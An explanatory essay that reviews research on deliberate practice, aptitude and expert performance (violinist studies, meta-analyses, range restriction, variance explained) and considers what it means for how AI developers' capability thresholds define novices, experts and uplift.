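# Practice and aptitude in expert performance, and what they mean for AI capability thresholds

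## Experts, novices and capability thresholds

Expert performance is skill at a level that most people who take up an activity never reach, such as a grandmaster's chess or a concert soloist's playing. Psychologists have argued for well over a century about how much of it comes from training and how much from abilities people had before they trained. The argument has had a practical use since late 2023, because companies that build the most capable AI models now publish safety policies in which many of the danger levels refer to human skill. For example, a level may be reached when a model lets a novice do what used to take an expert, or when it outperforms experts.

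A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site, counts the safeguards as part of the threshold but notes that other people mean the ability alone. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" threshold requires safeguards even while the model is still in development. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out steps to strengthen safeguards and expand testing.

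Capability thresholds refer to people because of how companies analyze misuse. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its 2025 survey, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, says analysts may ask what a model could do for low- and moderate-skilled actors who want a known chemical weapon, or for high-skilled actors who want a novel biological one. The tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly mention novices, experts and the world's leading experts.

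Anyone who writes a tier like that has to assume something about what separates experts from novices. If the difference is mostly information, a model that answers questions well could quickly close much of it. If it is mostly years of practice at the bench, good answers will close less of it, and a written test will overstate the danger. If aptitude also plays a large part, the same model may help some novices a lot and others hardly at all, so it matters how many novices a model must enable to meet the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it unclear whether the biology threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them, a 10,000-fold difference.

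### Four reference points

The words "novice" and "expert" cover at least four kinds of people. An untrained member of the public knows only as much about the field as ordinary schooling provides. A person with a basic technical degree, such as one in biology, has passed exams and done some supervised laboratory work but has never done the job. A working professional does the task for a living. The fourth group is the few people who are the best in the world at the task.

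OpenAI applies the word "novice" to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The description doesn't mention a degree, but it fits graduates much better than the untrained public. The two groups differ more than the shared word suggests, because graduates have had some training and, less obviously, have been through a selection process.

US data give a rough idea of how the filter works. *Persistence and Attrition in STEM Education and Training*, from NCSES, the US government's science statistics office, follows a national sample of students who were in ninth grade in 2009. Of those who began college with a major in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), 55% had completed a STEM degree or certificate by 2021. The figure was 71% for those who had scored in the top fifth on a grade 11 math test and 34% for those in the bottom fifth. STEM here includes psychology,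 social science and health, so these figures may not hold for a chemistry or engineering degree. The math score predicts who finishes, but it doesn't isolate inborn ability, because it also reflects schools and homes.

Undergraduates now have an average IQ of 102, against 100 for the population, according to Uttl, Violo and Gibson (2024) in *Meta-analysis*. Many textbooks put the figure at 115 or more, which they traced to data from the 1940s and 1950s, when few people went to college. College attendance now barely selects for measured ability, but students who choose certain subjects still differ before they start. Uttl and colleagues converted the admission test scores of 2021 high school graduates to an IQ scale and found averages of about 102 for those planning to major in education and about 118 for those planning to major in mathematics and statistics. So a "novice" with a physics or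 mathematics background probably scores well above the general public, while one from a less selective course may hardly differ at all. A trial that recruits science students as its novices is testing a partly selected group, and its results may not carry over to people who have not been selected in this way.

Working professionals and the world's best also differ in kind. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993), the paper that set off the modern dispute, held that mastering a field's existing knowledge and techniques is enough to make someone an expert. To become eminent, it argued, a person must also go beyond what teachers and rivals can already do and add something new. A policy concerned with known weapons needs a view about experts, and one concerned with novel weapons may need a view about eminent performers.

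### Three definitions of an expert

People judge who counts as an expert in at least three ways: by credentials and years in the field, by reputation among other practitioners, and by measured performance, meaning whether someone reliably does better than others on tasks that represent the field. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018) treats education, experience and professional standing as signs that someone is probably an expert, and contrasts them with clear cases, such as gold medalists, whose performance proves their expertise.

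People rarely check whether the three agree, but Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) did in *Expert Status and Performance*. They ran six workshops with a total of 123 life scientists, from relative beginners to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well everyone present, themselves included, would do on questions about the workshop's topic, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then all answered five to ten factual questions to which the organizers had the answers.

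Peer ratings rose with years of experience in every workshop, with correlations from about 0.5 to 0.8 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship). People's ratings of themselves also closely tracked their colleagues' ratings of them. But the correlation between peer ratings and accuracy was weak, positive in some workshops and negative in others, and never statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

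Reputation looks like a poor guide to accuracy here, but it may be slightly too strong to say that it is no guide. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and at most ten questions, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. In the final round of answers, the better-regarded people were closer to the truth in five of the six workshops, though only barely in one of those.

Credentials and years of experience can also differ in how well they track performance. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Those with a relevant formal qualification were more accurate, but those with longer work experience were not. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* cites several studies in which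 doctors with more years in practice were at risk of giving lower-quality care. Those doctors also trained longer ago, so outdated training may be part of the reason.

Capability thresholds should define expertise by measured performance, because the harm someone can do depends on their ability rather than their credentials. This definition is also the most expensive to apply, which becomes a problem when a developer wants an expert baseline, the scores of a sample of human experts against which to compare a model. If the developer picks the sample by degrees and job titles, it may include people who are not especially good at the task, and a model can then "beat experts" more easily than the phrase implies.

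### Practice, aptitude and uplift

Deliberate practice is structured activity designed to improve performance. Ericsson and colleagues contrasted it with play, which people do because they enjoy it, and with work, where they have to perform well and so rely on methods they already trust. In their baseball example, a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, perhaps one or two of them aimed at a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can face several hundred pitches, all aimed at that weakness. This is one reason to expect years on the job to be a poor measure of skill.

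Researchers disagree about whether a teacher must design deliberate practice, and the 1993 paper has wording that supports either side. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) take the strict view that the term requires individual training by a qualified teacher, a goal that the learner can hold in mind, immediate feedback, and repeated attempts that come closer to the goal. When learners direct such work themselves, as chess players do when they study positions alone, Ericsson and Harwell call it purposeful practice. They call just doing the activity, such as playing a friendly game of tennis or spending a day at the office, naive practice. Other researchers use the broader definition, so people who disagree about the effect of "deliberate practice" may be counting different hours.

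Aptitude means relatively stable differences between people, measured before training, that affect how well or how fast they learn a skill. These differences need not be innate, so a high school math score can count as aptitude for a chemistry course even though it reflects years of teaching.

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to put into words and is usually learned by doing or watching. A recipe can give the temperature of the oil, but a cook judges the heat by the sound. If a laboratory technique depends heavily on tacit knowledge, even accurate written advice can convey only part of it.

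The novice-expert gap is the difference in performance between an untrained person and an expert, as distinct from the differences among experts. Novice uplift is how much better people with little training do with a model than with other tools alone. In the basic design described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), researchers have novices carry out a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and compare their success rates. Expert uplift is the same comparison for people who already have the training. A large uplift in either group can still leave a large gap. For example, if a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 10%, they are five times as likely to succeed, but 90% of them still fail.

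### Correlation and variance explained

Much of the evidence on practice and aptitude consists of correlations, which can be pictured on a chart. A chart of a hundred pianists might show each one as a dot, with hours of practice on the horizontal axis and judges' scores for their playing on the vertical axis. The correlation is 1 if all the dots lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they form a shapeless cloud. Real data usually fall between the two, in a tilted cloud.

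Suppose you have to guess each pianist's score. If you know nothing about them, your best guess is the average every time, and the average of your squared errors is called the variance. If you then learn each pianist's hours of practice, you can guess from the straight line that best fits the cloud, which reduces your average squared error. The fraction by which it falls is the variance explained, and it equals the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 therefore explains 25% of the variance, and one of 0.2 explains 4%.

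Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice*, a summary of a 2014 review of the research, reports that deliberate practice accounts for about 12% of individual differences in performance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The 12% describes differences within the group on the chart. It does not mean that 12% of anyone's skill came from practice, and it does not show how far the whole group is from people who have never touched a piano. The correlation also does not establish causation, since practice may improve pianists' playing but promising pianists may also choose to practice more.

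The choice of group matters too. In the general population, height would help a lot in predicting who can play basketball. In a professional league, where nearly everyone is tall, it would predict much less, although the game depends on height as much as ever. This is range restriction: the distortion of a correlation when the people in a study differ less on some factor than the wider population does. It affects the ability side of the dispute directly. Ericsson and colleagues cited correlations of only about 0.2 between ability measures and career success among scientists, engineers and doctors, but these were people who had completed the required training, and so had already come through the filter. In the same passage they reported a review of job studies that corrected for range restriction and for unreliable performance measures, and there cognitive ability correlated at about 0.5 with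 early job performance. (They also cited evidence that the link weakens as workers gain experience.)

### How the dispute began

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist, made the first systematic case for talent in 1869. He found that eminent people in Britain were more likely to have eminent close relatives than eminent distant ones, and concluded that eminence is inherited. But close relatives share homes, money and contacts as well as genes, so this pattern alone doesn't establish inheritance as the cause. Galton's idea of "natural ability" included zeal and the power to do a great deal of laborious work, as well as intellectual capacity. He also accepted that training improves people, but thought the gains dwindle until each person reaches a maximum set by heredity, which he called "a rigidly determinate quantity".

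In work first published in the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a strong chess player himself, had players of different standards think aloud over chess positions. The grandmasters did not search much further ahead than good club players did, but they could rebuild most of a position from a real game from memory after looking at it for a few seconds.

William Chase and Herbert Simon took this up in 1973 and added boards with the pieces scattered at random. On those boards the master's advantage largely disappeared, so it had to come from familiarity with the patterns that occur in real games rather than from a better memory in general. Simon and Chase compared a master's stored knowledge to an adult native speaker's vocabulary, and observed that nobody had become a grandmaster without roughly ten years of intense preparation. Their experiment showed what a master has acquired,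 but not why some people acquire it faster than others, or at all.

K. Anders Ericsson, a Swedish psychologist, worked with Chase on a more direct test of what training can do. As Ericsson and Harwell recount, he and Chase had college students with average scores on ability tests practice remembering strings of digits in several hundred hour-long sessions over more than a year. One student's performance rose by more than 1,000%. Ericsson then looked for similar training outside the laboratory and found it in classical music, which led to the 1993 study of violinists at a music academy. Drawing on that study and a wide review of other fields, Ericsson and colleagues argued that differences in skill, even among elite performers, closely follow the amount of deliberate practice. They argued that the inherited traits with a direct role were largely limited to general levels of activity and emotionality,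 and to physical features such as height in some sports.

Most people met the idea as the "10,000-hour rule". The journalist Malcolm Gladwell cited the 1993 paper as the main evidence for this rule in his 2008 bestseller *Outliers*. Ericsson and Harwell disowned the rule, writing that the research had found no magic number and that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours. They also pointed out that Gladwell's examples included hours of public performance and paid work, which the 1993 definition of deliberate practice excludes.

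## Why variance explained is not the size of the gap

Suppose a hundred pianists at a conservatory have each practiced for exactly 10,000 hours. Some still play better than others, but hours of practice explain none of the variance in how well they play, because everyone has the same number. Without that practice, though, they would all be beginners.

Real groups are less uniform, but the less their members differ in how much they have practiced, the less of the variance practice can explain, no matter how much each of them gained from it. So the 12% average from the 2014 review doesn't measure practice's share of the gap between novices and experts, which is what matters for a threshold about novices.

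Ericsson's critics accept that training can greatly improve a person's performance. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, cite his own digit-memory experiment as an example. They say the dispute is over how far differences in training explain differences in skill between people. The correlation between training and skill could be positive, zero or negative even if everyone improves with training. It would be negative if, for example, slow learners trained the most and still ended up less skilled.

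*Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) uses an invented farming example to show the difference between a factor's share of variance and its effect. Plants reach a mean height of 80, 50 or 20 units with expensive, average or cheap fertilizer, and 55, 50 or 45 units depending on their breed. Fertilizer accounts for about 97% of the variance in height. If the farmer had used average fertilizer everywhere, its share would be zero, but switching to the expensive kind would still add 30 units.

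### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real skill. We assume that each doubling of practice hours raises performance by the same amount, so going from 100 to 200 hours helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. We therefore measure practice by the base-2 logarithm of hours, which rises by 1 with each doubling. We also assume that this logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 among practitioners (the standard deviation is a measure of spread, equal to the square root of the variance). About two-thirds of practitioners then have between half and twice the typical number of hours.

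Finally, assume that practice measured this way correlates 0.45 with performance and that the link is causal. The correlation is close to the averages Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) found for music, games and sports in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*. Practice then explains 0.45 squared, or about 20%, of the variance.

When both quantities are in standard deviations, the correlation is also the slope of the best-fitting line. One doubling of practice therefore corresponds to an increase of 0.45 standard deviations in performance. Going from 10 hours to 10,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, which corresponds to an increase of about 4.5 standard deviations.

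Everything other than practice accounts for the remaining 80% of the variance. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.89, so a person who is two standard deviations above average in everything else gains about 1.8 standard deviations of performance. "Everything else" includes teaching, the quality of practice, health, luck and measurement error as well as talent.

So practice, which explains a fifth of the variance among practitioners, makes a difference of 4.5 standard deviations between a beginner and an expert, while a large advantage in everything else makes a difference of 1.8. Between two practitioners with 4,000 and 8,000 hours, practice makes a difference of only 0.45, so a large advantage in everything else matters more. The two effects are equal at about four doublings, when one person has practiced sixteen times as much as the other.

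Hambrick and colleagues cite a study of a Buenos Aires chess club whose members reported needing anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to become masters. That almost eightfold range is only about three doublings, which amount to about 1.35 standard deviations in the example. Fairly ordinary differences in everything else could offset that, so most of the improvement from beginner to master could still come from practice.

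### How well the example holds up

The obvious weakness of this calculation is that it extrapolates. If the typical practitioner has 3,000 hours of practice, about 95% of practitioners have between 750 and 12,000. A person with 10 hours is more than eight doublings below the typical practitioner. The group contains nobody with so few hours, so the calculation extends the line down to that point.

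Chess ratings offer a rough check on the size of the gap. *Playing off the curve* (Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues, 2014) used the records of the German chess federation, where the average rating is 1,387 points and the standard deviation is 389. Beginners start at around 800 and grandmasters are above 2,500, a gap of about 4.4 standard deviations. The close match to 4.5 is partly luck, and the 4.4 includes everything that separates grandmasters from beginners, not just practice.

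In the same records, players who entered tournaments between the ages of 6 and 9 and competed every year for at least ten years had gained an average of 894 points, or 2.3 standard deviations, by the tenth year. Some of that gain presumably came from growing up. The gain took them about halfway to grandmaster level, though most had probably practiced far less than 10,000 hours.

The shape of the learning curve matters even more. There is some support for roughly steady gains with each doubling of practice. *Faithfulness-boost effect*, a study of online gamers, found that average skill plotted against games played makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so each doubling of games played multiplies average skill by a constant factor. But averages can hide what individuals do. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analyzed 25,280 people's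 learning curves on four cognitive tasks and found that several connected curves fit them better than a single smooth one. People often got briefly worse, then rose above their previous level.

Gaschler and colleagues compared two curves for each of 1,383 chess players. One was a power curve, like the gamers' average, and the other was an exponential curve, in which a player closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to a ceiling each year. For example, a player who starts at 1,000 with a ceiling of 1,500 might gain 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second. The exponential curve fit the first five years better for 88% of players and predicted later years better for 62%. But among the youngest starters, its predictions typically missed by about 200 points, or half a standard deviation, while the power curve's missed by about 380. Many players fit neither curve. The youngest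 starters improved faster after the first few years than at the start, partly because they began to play more games.

The correlation alone doesn't determine the size of the gap, which also depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose the worked example keeps the 0.45 correlation and the typical 3,000 hours, but uses an exponential curve, in which each hour of practice closes the same small fraction of the remaining distance to a ceiling. If people get 63% of the way to the ceiling in 1,000 hours, the gap between 10 and 10,000 hours is about 3.9 standard deviations. If that takes them 3,000 hours, the gap is about 2.1, only slightly more than the 1.8 for everything else. The gap is larger when the curve flattens earlier because people have then made more of their improvement before they count as practitioners, and a correlation among practitioners doesn't measure that earlier improvement.

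Gains from practice can also stop completely. Ericsson and Harwell describe older expert pianists who had accumulated about 57,700 hours of solitary practice, against 17,900 for young experts. The extra hours would be worth about 0.8 standard deviations in the worked example, but the older pianists played no better. Ericsson and Harwell's explanation is that much of the older pianists' later practice only maintained the skill they already had. Aging may also have reduced their performance.

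Dropout is the third problem. People tend to quit activities they do badly at, so those with many hours are partly a selected group. Suppose half of all beginners would gain 6 standard deviations over 10,000 hours and the other half would gain 3, but the slower half quit. Everyone who reaches 10,000 hours has gained 6, although the average beginner would have gained 4.5 if no one had quit.

*Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (Wei, Wang and Dong, 2026), which used recordings of 1,074 Chinese learners singing, has a similar issue. Average accuracy rose from 66% on the first attempt at a pitch to 73% on the thirtieth, but each average includes only the learners who made that many attempts, so some of the rise may reflect which learners continued.

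Dropout also makes aptitude look less important than it was among beginners. In *Ability and Nonability Predictors of Real-World Skill Acquisition*, novices all received the same training in solving a Rubik's Cube, and reasoning and spatial ability correlated 0.56 to 0.59 with the skill they acquired. Studies of existing chess players find a correlation of about 0.24 between cognitive ability and skill, and the Rubik's Cube researchers attribute the difference partly to dropout. If everything other than practice varied twice as much among beginners as among practitioners, a two-standard-deviation advantage in those other factors would be worth 3.6 in the worked example, close to the 4.5 for practice.

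The example shows that practice could account for most of the gap in a field even if it explains only a small share of the variance. It doesn't prove that this is true of any particular field.

### Unreliable measurement

Random errors in measurement pull a correlation toward zero, which statisticians call attenuation. People misremember how much they practiced, and a single competition is a noisy guide to how good someone is. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people, so a perfect measure has a reliability of 1. The formula is:

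observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the practice measure × reliability of the performance measure)

Dividing the variance explained by the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects it for measurement error. In their reanalysis of the practice studies they considered valid, Ericsson and Harwell found an average correlation of 0.54, which explains 29% of the variance. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for remembered practice and 0.8 for performance, which gives a product of 0.48. Dividing 29% by 0.48 gives a corrected figure of 61%.

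The result is very sensitive to the first of those numbers, the reliability of remembered practice. In a reanalysis of chess and music studies, Hambrick and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.8, based partly on earlier statements by Ericsson. With that value, the 29% would rise to only 46%. The lower reliability seems more plausible for memories that go back decades, since musicians' and chess players' estimates of even their current practice correlated only 0.6 to 0.74 with their diaries. But the formula assumes that the errors are random. If successful players tend to exaggerate their hours, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

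Baseball provides an extreme example of attenuation. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated that differences in batting skill explain about 0.3% of the variance in whether a major-league player gets a hit in a single at-bat. The median guess among his colleagues in Yale's psychology department was 25%. The result of one at-bat is mostly noise, but the noise averages out over many at-bats. On Abelson's figures, and if at-bats are independent, the same differences in skill would explain about 61% of the variance in batting averages over 500 at-bats.

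### Range restriction

Major-league batters are also all extremely good compared with the general public, which is the range restriction described earlier. Correcting for it takes the correlation in the narrow group (r) and the ratio of the wider group's standard deviation to the narrow group's (u):

correlation in the wider group = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

In the worked example, r is 0.45, so practice explains 20% of the variance. Adding enough beginners to raise the standard deviation of practice from one doubling to three increases the correlation to 0.83. Practice then explains 70% of the variance, although each doubling still goes with the same difference in performance. In an elite group whose standard deviation of practice is a quarter of the practitioners', the share falls below 2%. These figures assume that the line has the same slope in every group and that people scatter around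 it equally widely.

Ericsson and Harwell argue that every sample in the practice studies has a restricted range because it leaves out complete beginners. Even amateurs must play a lot of chess before they get a rating. Hambrick and colleagues accept that restriction lowers the correlation among elite athletes, where practice explained only 1% of the variance, but reply that the 1993 paper explicitly included elite performers in its claim. Both arguments seem right, but they concern different comparisons. The absence of beginners is a good reason to think practice matters more for the gap between novices and experts than the studies suggest, but it doesn't support a claim about differences among elite performers.

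The correction can also fail, especially when a group is selected by performance. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, compared the German chess records with those of FIDE, the international federation. For years FIDE listed only strong players, so its records omit anyone who gave up before becoming good enough. Young players first appear in them at around age 10, already rated about 1,900, and then improve slowly. The German players start as novices and improve much faster.

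A cutoff like that distorts the slope as well as the spread, and the formula above doesn't correct the slope. Anyone who clears the cutoff with few hours of practice must have had other advantages, so the low-practice players on the list are unusually strong for their hours, which makes practice look less useful than it was.

### When ability changes the rate of learning

Unreliable measurement and range restriction distort the shares researchers calculate for practice and everything else. A deeper problem is that a statement like "30% practice, 70% talent" may have no correct version. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, you can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, you can't tell who contributed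 more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

Practice and aptitude are like mortar and bricks if aptitude affects how much people gain from practice. A simple illustrative model is:

performance = 0.4 × D + 0.1 × D × A

D is the number of doublings of practice since a person started, and A is their aptitude, in standard deviations above or below average. The last part, called an interaction term, multiplies the two, so each doubling adds 0.4 points for a person of average aptitude and 0.6 for a person two standard deviations above average. After ten doublings, the average person has 4 points and the high-aptitude person has 6.

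With average aptitude, this person would have had 4 points instead of 6, so aptitude seems to account for 2 points. With no practice, they would have had 0, so practice seems to account for all 6. These contributions add up to 8 points, or 133% of the 6 they have.

Dividing up a group's variance avoids totals above 100%, but the shares depend on the group. The table applies the same model to recent starters and veterans. In both groups, practice has a standard deviation of one doubling, aptitude has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated.

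| Average practice | Variance from practice | Variance from aptitude | Variance from the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 10 doublings | 14% | 85% | 1% |

A researcher who studied the recent starters would attribute the skill mostly to practice, while one who studied the veterans would attribute it mostly to aptitude. Both would probably dismiss the interaction between practice and aptitude as tiny, although in this model aptitude affects skill only through that interaction. Detecting interactions also takes larger samples than detecting separate effects. Lewontin warned that studies over a narrow range of conditions usually understate interactions badly.

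He also pointed out that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. If all the recent starters went on to complete exactly ten doublings, they would all have the same amount of practice, but the standard deviation of their performance would rise from about 0.46 to 1.

In *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues (2019) found evidence of this kind of interaction in chess. They followed players through their careers and found that more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice and reached a higher peak. In other skills, practice could instead help slower starters catch up, in which case the interaction term would be negative and the differences would shrink with training.

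Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues conclude that it is futile to ask about the relative importance of such intertwined factors. They are right that no single split applies to everyone, but their conclusion goes too far if it rules out every comparison. Northcott's solution is to state exactly what is being compared with what. In the model above, going from five doublings to ten adds 2 points for a person of average aptitude and 3 for someone two standard deviations above average, and neither number depends on who else is in the group.

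## Studies that count hours of practice

Researchers usually study practice over a lifetime by asking performers at different levels to estimate how many hours they practiced in each past year. They then add up the hours and check whether the better performers have higher totals.

### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson and colleagues' 1993 study of violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin became the model for later studies. The professors named students who could become international soloists, and ten of them formed the "best" group. Ten "good" violinists came from the same department. Ten more came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards, and the researchers called them the "music teachers" after their most likely career. All thirty had practiced for years, so the study compares trained musicians with one another rather than with novices.

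Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practiced alone in every year since they took up the violin. By age 18, the best group had practiced an average of 7,410 hours, the good group 5,301 and the music teachers 3,420. Ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras recalled an average of 7,336 hours by the same age, nearly the same as the best students.

To check these memories, Ericsson and colleagues had the students keep a diary in 15-minute blocks for a week. The students' estimates of a typical week correlated fairly well with the diaries but were about five hours too high, apparently because they reported how much they aimed to practice. The error was similar in all three groups, so it probably didn't cause the differences between them.

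That is some reassurance about estimates for the current week, but much less about what a 23-year-old remembers of practicing at nine. Ericsson and colleagues checked the estimates for earlier years against diaries that award-winning young musicians had kept for two other German studies. At 13 the prizewinners practiced 13.7 hours a week, close to the 12.2 that the best violinists recalled. At 17 they practiced 15.5 hours, less than the 19.2 that the best group recalled and even the 16.8 that the good group recalled. Ericsson and colleagues still considered the match reasonably close.

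The famous 10,000-hour figure comes from the same totals two years later, at age 20, when the best group had averaged just over 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the music teachers about 4,600. The figure is an average for ten students who were still in training, and their average at age 18 was about 7,400. The study does not identify 10,000 hours as the point where someone becomes an expert. Ericsson later rejected the 10,000-hour rule, but he had helped spread it. Hambrick and colleagues quote an article of his in the *Harvard Business Review* that gave "a minimum of 10 years (or 10,000 h)" for winning international competitions.

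### A replication in Cleveland

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violinists, 13 in each group. Recruiting them took four years. They kept the interview and diary but changed some procedures that could have biased the original. The Berlin researchers had told students the study's purpose, and nothing in their paper indicates that the interviewers were unaware of each student's group. In Cleveland, the interviewers didn't know which group each student was in, and the students didn't know they had been divided into groups.

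This time the good violinists had practiced the most by age 18, averaging 9,844 hours, compared with 8,224 for the best group and 4,558 for the less accomplished group. The difference between the top two groups could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the claim that the best players had practiced more. Even in Berlin the groups must have overlapped a lot. Macnamara and Maitra cite an interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours, published by Ericsson in 2014, for the best Berlin group at age 18. At least some of the best students had therefore practiced less than the average good student.

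One weakness of the Cleveland replication is that its top two groups may have been close in skill, which would leave little difference for practice to explain. In both studies, professors sorted the students, and nobody measured how well they played. The closest measure is the number of successful competition entries. In Berlin, the best group averaged 2.9 and the good group 0.6, a clear difference. In Cleveland, the averages were 13.3 and 8.7, and the difference was not statistically significant.

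Macnamara and Maitra also report that practice explained 26% of the variance in their study, against 48% in the original. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because the 48% comes from combining the top two Berlin groups and appears to include an upward adjustment for sorting people into categories. The test statistics in the 1993 paper imply that the original share was about 38% on the three-group comparison that Macnamara and Maitra used. The margin of error for their 26% runs from 3% to 44%, so the two estimates don't clearly differ.

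The studies agree that students in the more selective programs had practiced nearly twice as much as the rest. But the finding that the amount of practice distinguishes the best students from the very good ones did not replicate.

### The 2014 review

Samples of 30 or 39 people are too small to settle much, so Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled the results of many studies in 2014. They went through 9,331 potentially relevant articles and wrote to researchers for unpublished data. They included a study if it cited Ericsson's work, measured performance, and recorded the accumulated amount of some activity they could interpret as deliberate practice. This left 88 studies with 157 correlations between practice and performance, only 10 of them negative.

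Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald later corrected the review in *Corrigendum* (2018). The table gives the original and corrected shares of variance explained. The corrected shares come from Hambrick and colleagues.

| Field | Correlations | People | Published in 2014 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
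| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All | 157 | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

The correction changes little, and the fields stay in the same order. The overall figure is the one people quote most, but it is the least useful because about half of the people in the review were in education studies, most of which compared university students' study time with their grades. Those studies pull the average well below the figures for music, games and sports.

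How researchers measured performance also made a large difference. In the original figures, practice explained 26% of the variance when they compared groups, such as amateurs and professionals, but only 8% when they used a standardized objective score, such as a chess rating. This may be partly because researchers often choose to compare groups that are far apart in skill.

In a second study in the 1993 paper, Ericsson and colleagues compared 12 expert pianists with 12 amateurs. The experts practiced alone for 26.7 hours in the diary week and the amateurs for 1.9. With both groups in one analysis, the correlation between practice and performance was the second highest of the 157 in the 2014 review. The review also counted results from a 1996 paper that used much of the same data but analyzed experts and amateurs separately. Ericsson and Harwell found that the correlation for the experts alone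 was the third lowest in the review.

### Elite athletes

Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016), in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*, pooled 63 correlations from 34 studies with 2,765 athletes. Deliberate practice explained 18% of the variance in performance overall, but only 1% among elite athletes, which was not statistically significant.

Range restriction must account for some of that drop. Macnamara and colleagues tried to limit the problem by defining "elite" broadly, as anyone from national-level competitors to Olympic gold medalists. Ericsson and Harwell object that none of the studies with elite samples measured practice in a way they accept, so they consider the question open. Even so, the studies done so far do not support the 1993 claim about elite performers.

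The sports review also found that highly skilled athletes had not started their sport any younger than less skilled ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 1993 account, in which an early start is an advantage because it leaves more time to practice.

### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson's main reply to both reviews was that they had measured the wrong thing. Ericsson (2016) complained that the sports review counted almost any sport-related activity, including group activities, watching games on television, play and competition. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study in which state-level athletes had spent nearly twice as many hours as international athletes watching their sport on television, while the international athletes had spent eight times as many hours in individual sessions with a coach. The reviewers averaged across all the activities, so the coaching estimates were never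 considered separately.

In *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), Macnamara's team replied that Ericsson's critique contained contradictions, omissions and errors. They also had evidence that counting only solitary practice, as the Berlin study did, makes little difference. In the 2014 review, solitary practice explained 23% of the variance in both games and music, about the same as practice of all kinds.

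That answers the complaint about group training well, but it doesn't address coaching. An average that includes television hours will obscure the eightfold difference. The difference is also hard to interpret, since international athletes presumably get more time with coaches partly because they are already good.

The disagreement about teacher-designed practice also affects which studies count. In 2014 Ericsson rejected 87 of the review's 88 studies, often because they didn't show that a teacher or coach had supervised most of the practice. Hambrick and colleagues point out that he had previously cited several of those studies as evidence for deliberate practice, including his own studies of darts, Scrabble and spelling bees. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), Ericsson denied that he had changed his criteria and listed five that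 he traced to the 1993 paper.

But the Berlin interviewers apparently asked the violinists only how long they had practiced alone, not who had designed their practice, so requiring practice to be teacher-designed would cast doubt on the founding study as well. Macnamara and Maitra found no earlier study that measured teacher-designed practice separately. When they did so in Cleveland, it explained 23% of the variance, compared with 26% for all solitary practice. The violinists also rated it slightly less useful for improving. This was a single small study, but it gives no sign that a stricter definition would reveal a much stronger effect.

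In their 2019 reanalysis, Ericsson and Harwell applied a more lenient version of Ericsson's criteria. They kept a result only if it met three conditions. The study had to measure performance that people could reproduce, which excluded course grades and coaches' ratings. The practice had to aim to improve that same performance, which excluded studies that correlated general piano practice with sight-reading. People also had to practice alone or with individual supervision, which excluded team training. Ericsson and Harwell kept 14 of the 157 correlations. The 29% figure in the previous section, and the 61% after correction for measurement error, come from these studies.

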